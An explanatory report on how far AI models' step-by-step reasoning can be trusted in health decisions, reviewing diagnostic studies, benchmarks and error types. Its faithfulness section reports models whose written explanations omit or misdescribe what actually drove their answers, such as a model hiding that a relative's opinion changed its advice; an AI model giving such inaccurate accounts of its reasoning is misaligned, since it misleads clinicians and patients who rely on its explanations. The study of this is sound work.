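# Reliability of Step-by-Step Reasoning by AI Models in Health and Public-Health Decisions

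## What is step-by-step reasoning by an AI model, and where does it enter health decisions?

Step-by-step reasoning by an AI model is the text a language model writes to set out intermediate steps before or alongside its answer. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and researchers call the steps a chain of thought. In medicine, a chain might list a patient's symptoms, compare possible diagnoses and end with advice to see a doctor that day. Patients, physicians and public-health researchers now use these models, and the written steps give them more to judge than an answer alone. How much they should rely on the steps depends on what the text is and how the model produced it.

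### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the question and the text so far. The software around the model picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Run *t* gives P(token *t* | question, tokens 1 to *t* − 1), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities.

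Each run of the model produces one token with a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. If the next token has to be the answer, all the work must fit into that run. A model that first writes 500 tokens of working gets 500 more runs before it answers, and the working becomes input for later runs. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is √169 = 13 cm, so a later step can add 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 cm. A mistake in the third side would also stay in the text, and later steps could build on it.

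*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain of reasoning as extra computational space whose contents influence the final answer. *Thinking*, the AI company Anthropic's developer guide to this feature of its Claude models, explains that a model that answers in a single pass has no room for scratch work, checking, or changing its approach halfway.

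Reasoning traces "really are just text", the programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in an August 2026 blog post. They do not show the model's internal workings. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS model, one marker precedes the reasoning and another precedes the final answer, and an ordinary program uses these markers to separate the two.

### Requested steps, trained chains and later explanations

The simplest way to get step-by-step reasoning from a model is to ask for it. For example, a clinician can add "work through the possible diagnoses step by step" to a question. The model can do this without further training because it has already learned from many worked solutions in its training text.

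Reasoning models write chains without being asked. Their developers give them problems with checkable answers, let them write at length, and reward the attempts that end correctly. Over many rounds, this favours chains that tend to lead to right answers, which are often long and include checks and abandoned attempts. Where the reward depends only on the final answer, a muddled or misleading step is not penalised if the answer is right. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from mid-2026, gives the length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Anthropic does not let developers switch the chain off on several of the strongest current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

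An explanation written after the answer is different from reasoning written before it, although the two can look identical on a screen. If a patient receives a diagnosis from a chatbot and then types "why do you think so?", the model writes its explanation with the answer already in its input, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce that answer. It may still describe accurately how the model reached the answer, but it may not. Barez and colleagues recount a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying digits, while researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had relied partly on something closer to a lookup table.

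### What users see

Few users of the leading products see a model's raw chain of thought. One exception is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose developer interface returns the full chain of thought with the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens and provides a summary only if the developer requests one. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the raw text. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain. A different model writes the summary, and the newest Claude models return an empty field unless the developer requests that summary.

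These are the rules for developers, and a hospital or consumer app built on such a model may show less. Lack and colleagues note that some products display only status labels such as "analysing" or "evaluating". So a physician who opens the "reasoning" panel in an app built on Claude is reading, at best, one model's summary of another model's text. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but the physician has no original to compare it with.

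The model a person gets also depends on what they pay. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June, announced GPT-5.5 Instant for free users, which is separate from the company's Thinking models. Paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol by July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* now lists GPT-6.2 under both the Instant and the Thinking options. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its Thinking models on the company's hardest health tests, which is some reason to doubt that a long deliberation on the screen means a better answer.

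### Accuracy, plausibility, faithfulness and calibration

People who call a model's reasoning "good" can mean several different things, and an invented case illustrates the differences. A 62-year-old woman with diabetes has had tightness across her chest for forty minutes. It began after a heavy meal, and she is sweating and feels sick. She asks a chatbot whether she can wait until morning. She should call an ambulance, because this may be a heart attack.

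Accuracy measures only whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model tells a woman with chest tightness and nausea to call an ambulance, reasoning that indigestion never causes nausea and so the problem must be her heart. The answer is accurate, but the reason is false, since indigestion often causes nausea. She is not harmed, but a patient with the same tightness and no nausea might be if the model applies the same rule.

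Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader. Suppose the model instead recommends an antacid and a night's rest. It explains that the pain followed a large meal, fullness and nausea are typical of reflux, she has no history of heart disease, and the pain has not spread to her arm. All of these statements could be true, and they read like a careful doctor's notes, but following the advice could kill her. The explanation leaves out her sweating and her diabetes. Diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack and can blunt its usual signs. A reader without medical training is unlikely to notice these omissions.

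Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. Suppose the woman mentions that her sister, a nurse, suspects her heart. The model advises an ambulance and cites the sweating and the diabetes. If the same message leaves out the sister's opinion, the model advises an antacid. The sister's opinion changed the answer, but the chain didn't mention it. The advice to call an ambulance is right and the reasons are medically sound, yet the explanation is unfaithful, and nobody could tell by reading it. Experiments of roughly this design have found the same behavior in real models.

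Barez and colleagues count a chain as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and describes correctly how they led to the decision. It need not list every internal computation. They break the idea into four requirements:

- Causal relevance: altering a step should matter to the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should really rest on the steps.
- Completeness: the chain should omit nothing decisive.
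- Soundness: the steps should follow the standards of correct reasoning.

Soundness fits awkwardly with the rest, as they partly concede, because a chain can accurately record bad reasoning that the model used. The false rule about nausea might be an example. This kind of failure would be useful to a clinician, who could find the error by reading the chain.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the model gave a 99% probability that the woman had had a heart attack, and hospital tests confirmed it. The diagnosis was right, but the confidence was unjustified because a patient's story leaves so much uncertain, which is why doctors also record the heart's electrical activity and test the blood for signs of muscle damage. Poor calibration shows up only across many cases. If the model gave the same 99% to a hundred people with similar stories and only forty of them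 had had heart attacks, it would be badly calibrated.

Researchers themselves conflate these properties. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 and used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort them by how much each relied on the chain as an account of a model's internal computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 (40%) relied on it in this way for a central part of their method or safety case. That share is a rough estimate, because the sample was small and a model did the sorting, but it was well above the 21.7% across the whole collection.

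### Where the reasoning enters health decisions

The most common setting is a patient using a chatbot alone. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Among those who use chatbots for health, 47% call the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% find it of little or no help. These ratings measure satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer that sounds plausible. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a report on a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, put use over the past year at 32%. The two surveys asked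 different questions, so their results can't be compared to tell whether use is growing.

The companies' own counts are far larger because they cover the world. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). That includes people preparing for an appointment or building a healthier routine as well as people with alarming symptoms. Many of them can't reach a doctor when they ask, since seven in ten of ChatGPT's healthcare conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). US users can now also connect their medical records, so a chain of reasoning may draw on laboratory results and medication lists that the patient never typed in. OpenAI executives told reporters at the launch that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to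 Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The Pew figures suggest that many people use chatbots for diagnosis anyway.

A clinician who asks a model for a second opinion is better placed to check its reasoning, because they have examined the patient, can order tests and are trained to spot a false step. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). In the survey, 72% said they had at least one AI tool in use. The headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%. The survey asked about AI in general, so some of that 17% may well be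 software that reads images and produces no step-by-step reasoning.

Software can also act on a model's output within a narrow task, without a person reading it first. For example, a program might handle renewals of prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets. The model writes a few reasoning steps, requests the latest kidney test from the patient's record, writes a few more steps once the result arrives, and then approves the renewal or passes it to a pharmacist. Both Anthropic and DeepSeek document models that write reasoning between such requests to outside tools. The reasoning helps determine the action, and a person may see it only in a log after something has gone wrong. A model that drafts replies to patients' messages, a use reported by 19% of the physicians in the AMA survey, does not trigger an action unreviewed as long as the physician reads the draft before sending it.

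Health agencies face different questions, such as whether a cluster of cases amounts to an outbreak or who should get a scarce vaccine first. Their evidence comes from case counts, news reports, policy documents and social-media posts, and is often late and incomplete. A false epidemic alert can affect a whole population, while a faulty clinical answer may harm one patient. In *Large Language Models at Population Scale*, Tang, Wang and colleagues reviewed 192 papers from 2023 to early 2026 on the use of language models in public health. Of these, 53 dealt with disease surveillance, 52 with health communication and misinformation, and only 18 with epidemic forecasting. The model most often extracts facts from text for an analyst or a statistical program to use. Fewer papers use it to simulate the effects of a policy. The review's counts of papers do not show how many agencies have used a language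 model.

### What researchers test the models on

Much of the evidence about medical reasoning comes from multiple-choice examinations. The best-known set, MedQA, takes its questions from medical licensing examinations. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, which makes it easy to compare the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. A high score shows that a model can apply textbook knowledge once somebody has picked out the relevant facts and listed the possible answers, but not that it would have asked about a relevant condition, such as diabetes, that nobody had mentioned. The questions are also public, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

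Vignettes, which are short written patient cases, can leave the answer open. Their main advantage is that a researcher can change the patient's sex or add a nurse's opinion, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's answer changes. But whoever writes a vignette has already decided which details matter enough to include. Real records contain contradictory notes, missing results and old diagnoses that nobody removed, so they test whether a model can find what matters. However, the model's answers are usually marked against what the treating doctors eventually concluded, and the doctors may have been wrong. The care is also already over, so the model's answers have no effect on what happens to the patient.

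In live visits, patients describe their problem in their own words and forget things, and someone then acts on the advice or ignores it. Only studies of these visits let researchers follow a model's answer through to what happens to the patient. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the model tested may be several versions old by the time the results are published.

Companies often test their models in ways that fall between a written vignette and a real patient visit. HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, consists of realistic health conversations that the company grades against criteria written by physicians. In a separate comparison, OpenAI had physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then judged a total of 3,500 replies from the physicians and GPT-5.5 Instant, and rated the model's replies higher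 on every criterion. This is a strong result for the quality of the text, but the panel's ratings may partly reflect how plausible the replies sounded, and no patient acted on the advice.

The same limit applies to a figure that an OpenAI vice-president gave reporters in July. According to Fierce Healthcare, the vice-president said the company's latest models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time in its evaluations. That week, a man in Florida sued OpenAI, alleging that advice from ChatGPT had delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. Neither the test score nor the lawsuit shows how often people who consult the chatbot at home with a real emergency fail to get help in time. Finding that out would require a study that follows them.

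## Does step-by-step reasoning make medical answers more accurate?

In two studies published in *Science* in 2026, AI systems outscored physicians. Those results do not show that the written steps caused the higher scores, because a reasoning model differs from an older model in more than its chain of thought. Cleaner tests ask one model the same question with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and their results have been much less encouraging.

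### A 2024 reasoning model against physicians

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, an early family of reasoning models. Five tested o1-preview, released in September 2024, on written cases. The sixth tested the finished o1 model, released that December, on the records of real emergency patients. For most of the written cases, earlier studies had already collected answers from physicians and from GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training.

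The first experiment used 143 difficult real cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles with solutions. For each case, o1-preview wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the findings. The list included the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%. Some of the cases may have been in the model's training data, but it did almost as well on those published after that data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% on earlier ones), and the difference could be due to chance. The model also chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where that question applied.

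In the second experiment, o1-preview worked through 20 virtual patients in four stages, and physicians graded its written reasoning on a ten-point scale. In the third, the model proposed next steps in managing five patients. The fourth used six diagnostic cases that researchers have never made public, so no model can have memorised them.

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
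| Exact or very close diagnosis on 70 of the published puzzles | 88.6% | 72.9% | – |
| Perfect score for written reasoning | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (in training) |
| Median score for managing five patients | 89% | 42% | 34% (41% with GPT-4's help) |
| Median score on six unreleased cases | 97% | 92% | 74% (76% with GPT-4's help) |

The improvement over GPT-4 was uneven. It was very large for management, but that was tested on only five cases. On the unreleased cases, GPT-4 had left little room to improve, and the estimated gain was 4.4 points, with a margin of error from 19 points worse to 28 points better. o1-preview did not list significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses than GPT-4 or the physicians did. These are the dangerous conditions that a doctor has to rule out first. In the fifth experiment, the models estimated how likely a disease was before and after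 a test result, and Brodeur and colleagues compared these estimates with those of 553 practitioners. The two models did about equally well overall, but o1-preview was much better on a case of suspected poor blood supply to the heart.

The sixth experiment came closest to practice. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from a Boston emergency department and gave o1 and two senior physicians the text of each patient's record as it stood at three points. At triage, when staff know least about the patient, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. After an emergency doctor had seen the patient, the figures were 72.4% for o1 and 61.8% and 52.6% for the physicians. At admission to a ward or intensive care, they were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians.

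In a sample of 76 patients, o1 led one physician by nine patients at triage and the other by 13. By admission, its lead over the better physician had fallen to two. Two more physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. Their grades matched only 54% of the time, so the scores depended a good deal on the grader's judgement.

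The doctors and the models saw only text, so the doctors could not see that a patient was grey and sweating or hear that they were short of breath, as they could at the bedside. The experiment also tested only diagnosis, whereas much of emergency care is deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home. Peter Brodeur warned that a model can name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. The models are now two years old, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer ones to do at least as well.

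The 2024 draft of *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues) described superhuman ability in every experiment. The published version says, more modestly, that the model outperformed physicians in every experiment. This still slightly overstates the results, since chance could also explain the model's lead over physicians on the six unreleased cases.

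### How researchers score clinical reasoning

The near-perfect marks for written reasoning need some care because they come from R-IDEA, a scale that medical educators developed to grade the notes doctors write when they admit a patient. Graders look for a summary that interprets the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation and a discussion of alternatives. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reports that graders using R-IDEA agree well (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), unlike those using the previous version (0.53 to 0.64). But the paper also points out that R-IDEA measures how well the reasoning is written down, not whether it drove the answer. A high score is therefore better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Models also easily produce tidy, complete notes, whereas a tired doctor who reasons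 well may write only two lines.

Other rubrics grade the content. Brodeur and colleagues graded the lists of diagnoses with the Bond score, which runs from zero (nothing on the list is close) to five (the list contains the exact diagnosis). MedR-Bench compares a model's steps with reference reasoning from 1,453 published patient cases. OpenAI's HealthBench adds up points for criteria of different weights, and a reply can lose points for harmful content.

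The weights matter a great deal. If a checklist has 18 minor items and two that the patient's life depends on, a reply that misses only those two still scores 90% when every item counts equally. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues, in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted criteria for five deliberately difficult scenarios. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those critical to safety. More than half of the critical criteria were not met by any model.

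### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft built a test in which the model has to gather the facts itself, whereas in all of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments someone else had already gathered them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the *New England Journal*'s puzzle cases into interactive encounters. Each case opens with a few sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. The physician or AI system then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. Another model grades the diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one. The researchers also estimate the total cost of the visits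 and tests.

Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors who debate each step. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities, and another picks the tests that best distinguish them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the others' work for consistency. Nori and colleagues ran it mainly on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

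| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for greatest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Trained reasoning may explain only part of the 29-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, because o3 also spent nearly three times as much, and more test results make a diagnosis easier. The debate among the five roles is a kind of step-by-step reasoning produced entirely by the prompt, without retraining o3. At the cheaper setting, it hardly changed o3's accuracy but cut the bill by about 70%. Across models from several companies, it raised accuracy by 11 points on average, so some of the others gained more than o3 did.

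The saving may well depend on having a role that objects to expensive tests. Without one, o3's costs were 2.6 times the physicians'. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports a similar result from a study of 200 cases, in which models' recommended tests and referrals cost 3.2 times as much as physicians'.

The comparison with physicians is the weakest part. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the 21 generalists had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The version published in *Science* in October 2026 partly addresses this objection. Generalists who could consult reference materials scored 36%, against 83% for Microsoft's system, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The system also did better than physicians on scenarios from a large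 database of emergency admissions, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But the generalists still worked alone, without the specialist they would have called in a hospital, on cases that a journal had picked for their difficulty.

A simulated patient is also easier to deal with than a real one. The model with the case file replies in clinical language, and when someone orders a test that the real doctors never ran, it generates a plausible result. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found only eight that might be a problem, so the simulation seems well made. But because every case in the set was striking enough to publish, the test can't show how often the system would look for a rare disease in someone with an ordinary cough. Reuters reported that Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, will test the system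 on triage in emergency waiting rooms.

### Asking for steps can lower accuracy

When o1-preview beats GPT-4, the cause may be its long chain of reasoning, newer training data, or another difference between the two models. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step changes only the prompt, so comparing its answers with and without that request isolates the effect of the steps. People often cite results from one kind of comparison as if they settled what the other would show.

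The equivalent check for a reasoning model would be to turn off its step-by-step reasoning, which developers do not always allow. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with its Thinking models is the closest recent evidence, but it also compares separate models.

Researchers have been asking AI models to reason step by step through medical questions since at least 2022. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) had experts examine the reasoning that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote for exam-style questions. The experts found that it could often read, reason and recall specialist knowledge. The benefit to accuracy was less clear, and Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, count this among the studies in which step-by-step reasoning brought no consistent improvement.

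Wu and colleagues then ran the comparison on a much larger scale, with 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks included picking out diseases and events from a note, assigning diagnosis codes and summarising. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step before answering.

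When asked to reason step by step, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) did worse. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Rewording the prompts for four of the models did not change the direction of the effect. Weaker models lost more than stronger ones, which is some reason to expect a smaller loss from models now on sale, though even the best of the 95 lost a little. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that writes out steps without being asked, so its result probably measures the effect of requesting more of them. That result is weak evidence about whether its reasoning training helped.

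Wu and colleagues link the losses to long chains that stray from the patient's record. They sorted each model's answers into ten groups by chain length. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5 percentage points in the shortest group to roughly 15 in the longest. Hard questions tend to draw longer chains, but when the models answered the same questions directly, their scores fell much less.

Wu and colleagues measured drift with a program that lists the medical concepts in a text. Coverage is the share of the record's concepts that the chain mentions. Overlap is the number of concepts that the record and the chain share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a record contains four concepts and the chain mentions three of them plus two of its own, coverage is 3/4 and overlap is 3/6. Models lost less accuracy by writing steps when coverage and overlap were higher. This is only a correlation,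 and simple records may be easier both to cover and to get right. Chains that ended in wrong answers also contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations, so errors may be common in steps that involve measurements.

Some of the loss may be unrelated to medicine. Summaries and open questions are scored by how many words the answer shares with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words can score poorly. Some models also often failed to return a usable answer after writing their steps, and Wu and colleagues left these out of the analysis of drift. That failure would also affect a hospital that feeds a model's answers into another program, but it is a different problem from bad reasoning.

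### From the first list of diagnoses to management

An average score can also hide the stage of a case at which a model fails. In *Large language model performance and clinical reasoning tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao and colleagues took 21 leading models through the same sequence of stages on 29 standard vignettes. The models were weakest at the start, when they had to reason from early information and list the possible diagnoses. They were strongest at the final diagnosis and at management, according to Jiang and colleagues.

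The typical failure was premature closure, which means settling on one diagnosis while others are still possible. For the woman with diabetes whose chest tightness began after a heavy meal, a good first list of diagnoses includes both reflux and a heart attack. Almost any model will identify the heart attack once blood tests show damage to the heart muscle, so a test that scores only the final diagnosis will miss any earlier mistake, such as advising her to take an antacid.

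The emergency cases only seem to conflict with this. o1 was least accurate at triage, and its lead over the physicians was widest there because their accuracy was even more affected by the limited information. A model can be better than a doctor at the first list of possible diagnoses and still be too unreliable for a patient at home, who has nobody to order the blood test.

### Saving the steps for questions that need them

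Many medical questions can be answered just by recalling a fact. *To Reason or Not to* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that has the model first judge whether a question calls for reasoning. If so, the model writes out its steps, and otherwise it answers directly. The prompt was tested on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three sets of exam questions and one set of questions about research abstracts.

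The selective prompt cut computing time by 13% to 45% compared with writing steps every time. Accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons, by less than three percentage points each time. It rose in the other two, once by almost six points, but that was only 14 more right answers on a set of 244 questions. The models usually wrote less text, nearly 50% less in the best case, but Llama wrote slightly more on two of the sets. When Zhan and colleagues set the length of Qwen's reasoning chains directly, accuracy peaked at around 200 to 300 words and then declined.

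The savings are real, but the method depends on the model correctly identifying which questions are hard. For most people with diabetes, "What is the usual dose of metformin?" requires only simple recall. But if the patient's kidneys are failing, the usual dose could be dangerous, and a model that skips the steps may not account for kidney function. Exam questions that look this routine seldom involve a hidden danger. A study by Alaa and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found that accuracy on exam items only weakly predicted accuracy on real clinical cases.

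### Where steps help and where they hurt

The case for step-by-step reasoning is strongest for problems where the model must combine many findings and choose what to do next, such as managing a patient or working out a diagnosis through questions and tests. Even there, the evidence for trained reasoning comes from comparing different models, and the evidence for prompting comes from a structured debate rather than a simple request to think step by step. Step-by-step reasoning makes little difference to plain recall or to cases the model can already solve without it.

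Step-by-step reasoning is most likely to reduce accuracy when the model only has to copy the answer from a text. A model that has to list the drugs in a discharge letter gains little by discussing them first, and every extra sentence is a chance to introduce a drug that isn't in the letter.

AI models may also be poor at judging how much new evidence should change a conclusion. The script concordance test, from medical education, gives a hypothesis and a new finding and asks how far the finding should shift belief, from −2 to +2. Answers are compared with those of an expert panel. For example, a normal first heart tracing makes a heart attack somewhat less likely but does not rule it out. Jiang and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such items to ten models, and that even the models built to reason scored well below their results on ordinary multiple-choice exams. The models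 chose the extremes too often and "no change" too rarely. Jiang and colleagues suspect that training on chains of thought may encourage models to commit too early, but no model was tested both with and without that training.

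## How does a fluent chain of reasoning reach a wrong conclusion?

A chain of reasoning can end in a wrong answer because the model lacks a medical fact, or because it has the facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them. Giving the model the right guideline can supply a missing fact, but it does little to help a model that overlooks a symptom the patient has already described.

### Missing knowledge or faulty inference

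Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, compared seven models with 22 experienced gastroenterologists. They used 67 difficult cases from Chinese casebooks and left out any they could find online. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, listed the correct diagnosis or a usefully close one in 76.1% of its answers, compared with an average of 29.5% for the physicians. Raters then sorted the models' wrong answers by cause, and five of the physicians did the same for their own.

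| Cause of the wrong answer | Five physicians | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | 64.3% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Ignored a key clue | 10.7% | 39.1% | 55.6% | 72.9% |
| Misinterpreted a key clue | 15.6% | 54.7% | 38.9% | 18.8% |

Physicians may have overstated how often their errors came from missing knowledge, since it is easier to admit not knowing a rare disease than missing a clue. The models' figures don't have that problem. Missing knowledge explained a larger share of errors in the two weakest models than in the stronger ones, at 19.3% for GPT-3.5 and 32.3% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

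*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing examination. With English instructions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 drew a wrong conclusion from correct facts in nine of its 13 errors, and GPT-4o in five of its 12. In one question, a boy has cut his finger and can't bend either of its two outer joints. Claude correctly explained that one tendon bends the middle joint and another bends the fingertip, and that both must have stopped working. It then answered that the boy had cut only the tendon that bends the fingertip.

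The model wrote those explanations after answering, so they may not show how it chose the answer. The reviewers also found the official answers to three of the questions debatable. Still, newer models are even less likely to have gaps in textbook knowledge. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination.

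Models' knowledge of local practice may be less reliable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended an emergency centre for a two-year-old who had probably had a fever-related seizure, whereas the Swiss answer was a same-day visit to the family doctor. But for examination questions and difficult written cases, faulty inference now looks like a larger problem than missing knowledge, and it takes several forms.

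### Errors that carry forward

Suppose a model calculates a paracetamol dose for a child who weighs 22 pounds, or 10 kilograms. It copies the weight as 22 kilograms, multiplies by 15 milligrams per kilogram and recommends 330 milligrams instead of 150. The recommended dose is more than twice the right one, even though the multiplication is correct.

Reasoning models often write chains of about two hundred steps and still answer most examination questions correctly. A simple calculation suggests that chains this long should nearly always contain such a slip, so it must leave something out. The calculation assumes that each step is right with probability *p* and that the steps are independent, so all *n* steps are right with probability *p* to the power *n*. For *p* = 0.98, that is 0.82 for ten steps, 0.36 for fifty and 0.02 for two hundred.

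Multiplying the accuracies of the steps together leaves out checking. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model catches and corrects half of its slips, the effective accuracy of each step rises to 99%, and the chance that all ten steps are right rises from 0.82 to 0.90. A model may also settle on its answer early, so that later steps have little influence on the result. If it had in effect chosen the right answer by the second step, a mistake in the seventh does no harm.

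The steps also depend on one another. One misread weight can make every later line of a dose calculation wrong, so errors come in clusters. For the same average error rate per step, more chains will be entirely right than the formula predicts, but those that go wrong will contain several errors that are consistent with one another. A reader who checks the paracetamol calculation for contradictions will therefore find none.

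Yadav, Maughan and Subbian (2025), in *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors for Complex Computational Phenotyping*, expected longer responses to contain more errors, as they would if errors simply accumulated with each step. They had three small models sort intensive-care records by the kind of breathing support each patient had received, and checked samples of the responses by hand for faulty logic. Longer responses did not contain more errors for the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three. This is one small model on one task, but it suggests that the number of steps is a poor guide to whether a chain has gone wrong.

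### Fixing on one finding

Doctors call it anchoring when a colleague settles on an early impression and discounts whatever doesn't fit. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, found something similar in the reasoning chains of DeepSeek R1. The model answered 93 of 100 MedQA examination questions correctly, and they examined each of the seven errors.

In one of them, a 48-year-old woman has a blistering rash brought on by sunlight. The model correctly identified porphyria cutanea tarda, a disorder usually treated first by regularly removing blood to lower the body's iron. It then chose a tablet instead because her ferritin, a blood marker of iron stores, was normal. The model based the treatment on this single laboratory result, although removing blood can control the disease even when iron stores are normal.

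Another error could have led to a patient losing a leg. The model correctly identified that a clot was blocking an artery in a 68-year-old man, and it emphasised the urgency of restoring blood flow. It then chose surgery to remove the clot, but the correct next step was a heparin drip to stop the clot from growing.

Moëll and colleagues' labels warrant some caution. They class the case of a vomiting newborn as anchoring, but they also report that the chain reached the correct option and the model then gave the letter of a different one. The failure occurred between the reasoning and the answer, and a clinician who saw only the letter could not have noticed it. Moëll and colleagues also warn that names borrowed from human psychology describe the text and may not describe the process behind it.

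A model can also overlook the one phrase that determines the correct answer. Strasser and colleagues' questions include a pregnant woman with Rh-negative blood who has antibodies against Rh-positive blood. These antibodies can harm the fetus only if it has inherited Rh-positive blood from its father. Her earlier child, who needed blood exchanges after birth, came from her first marriage, so the next step is to find out the current father's blood group. GPT-4o dismissed his blood group as no longer relevant and recommended an ultrasound scan to look for anaemia in the fetus. It explained the antibodies correctly but missed the words "first marriage".

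### Matching a familiar pattern

Some wrong answers look like the most common way to continue a familiar story. In another of the Swiss questions, a 20-year-old man develops a fever a few weeks after a trip to the tropics, with swollen lymph nodes, an enlarged spleen and low blood counts. GPT-4o answered dengue, but the correct answer was a recent HIV infection. Strasser and colleagues judged that the model had given the trip too much weight, since neither the symptoms nor their timing was specific to dengue.

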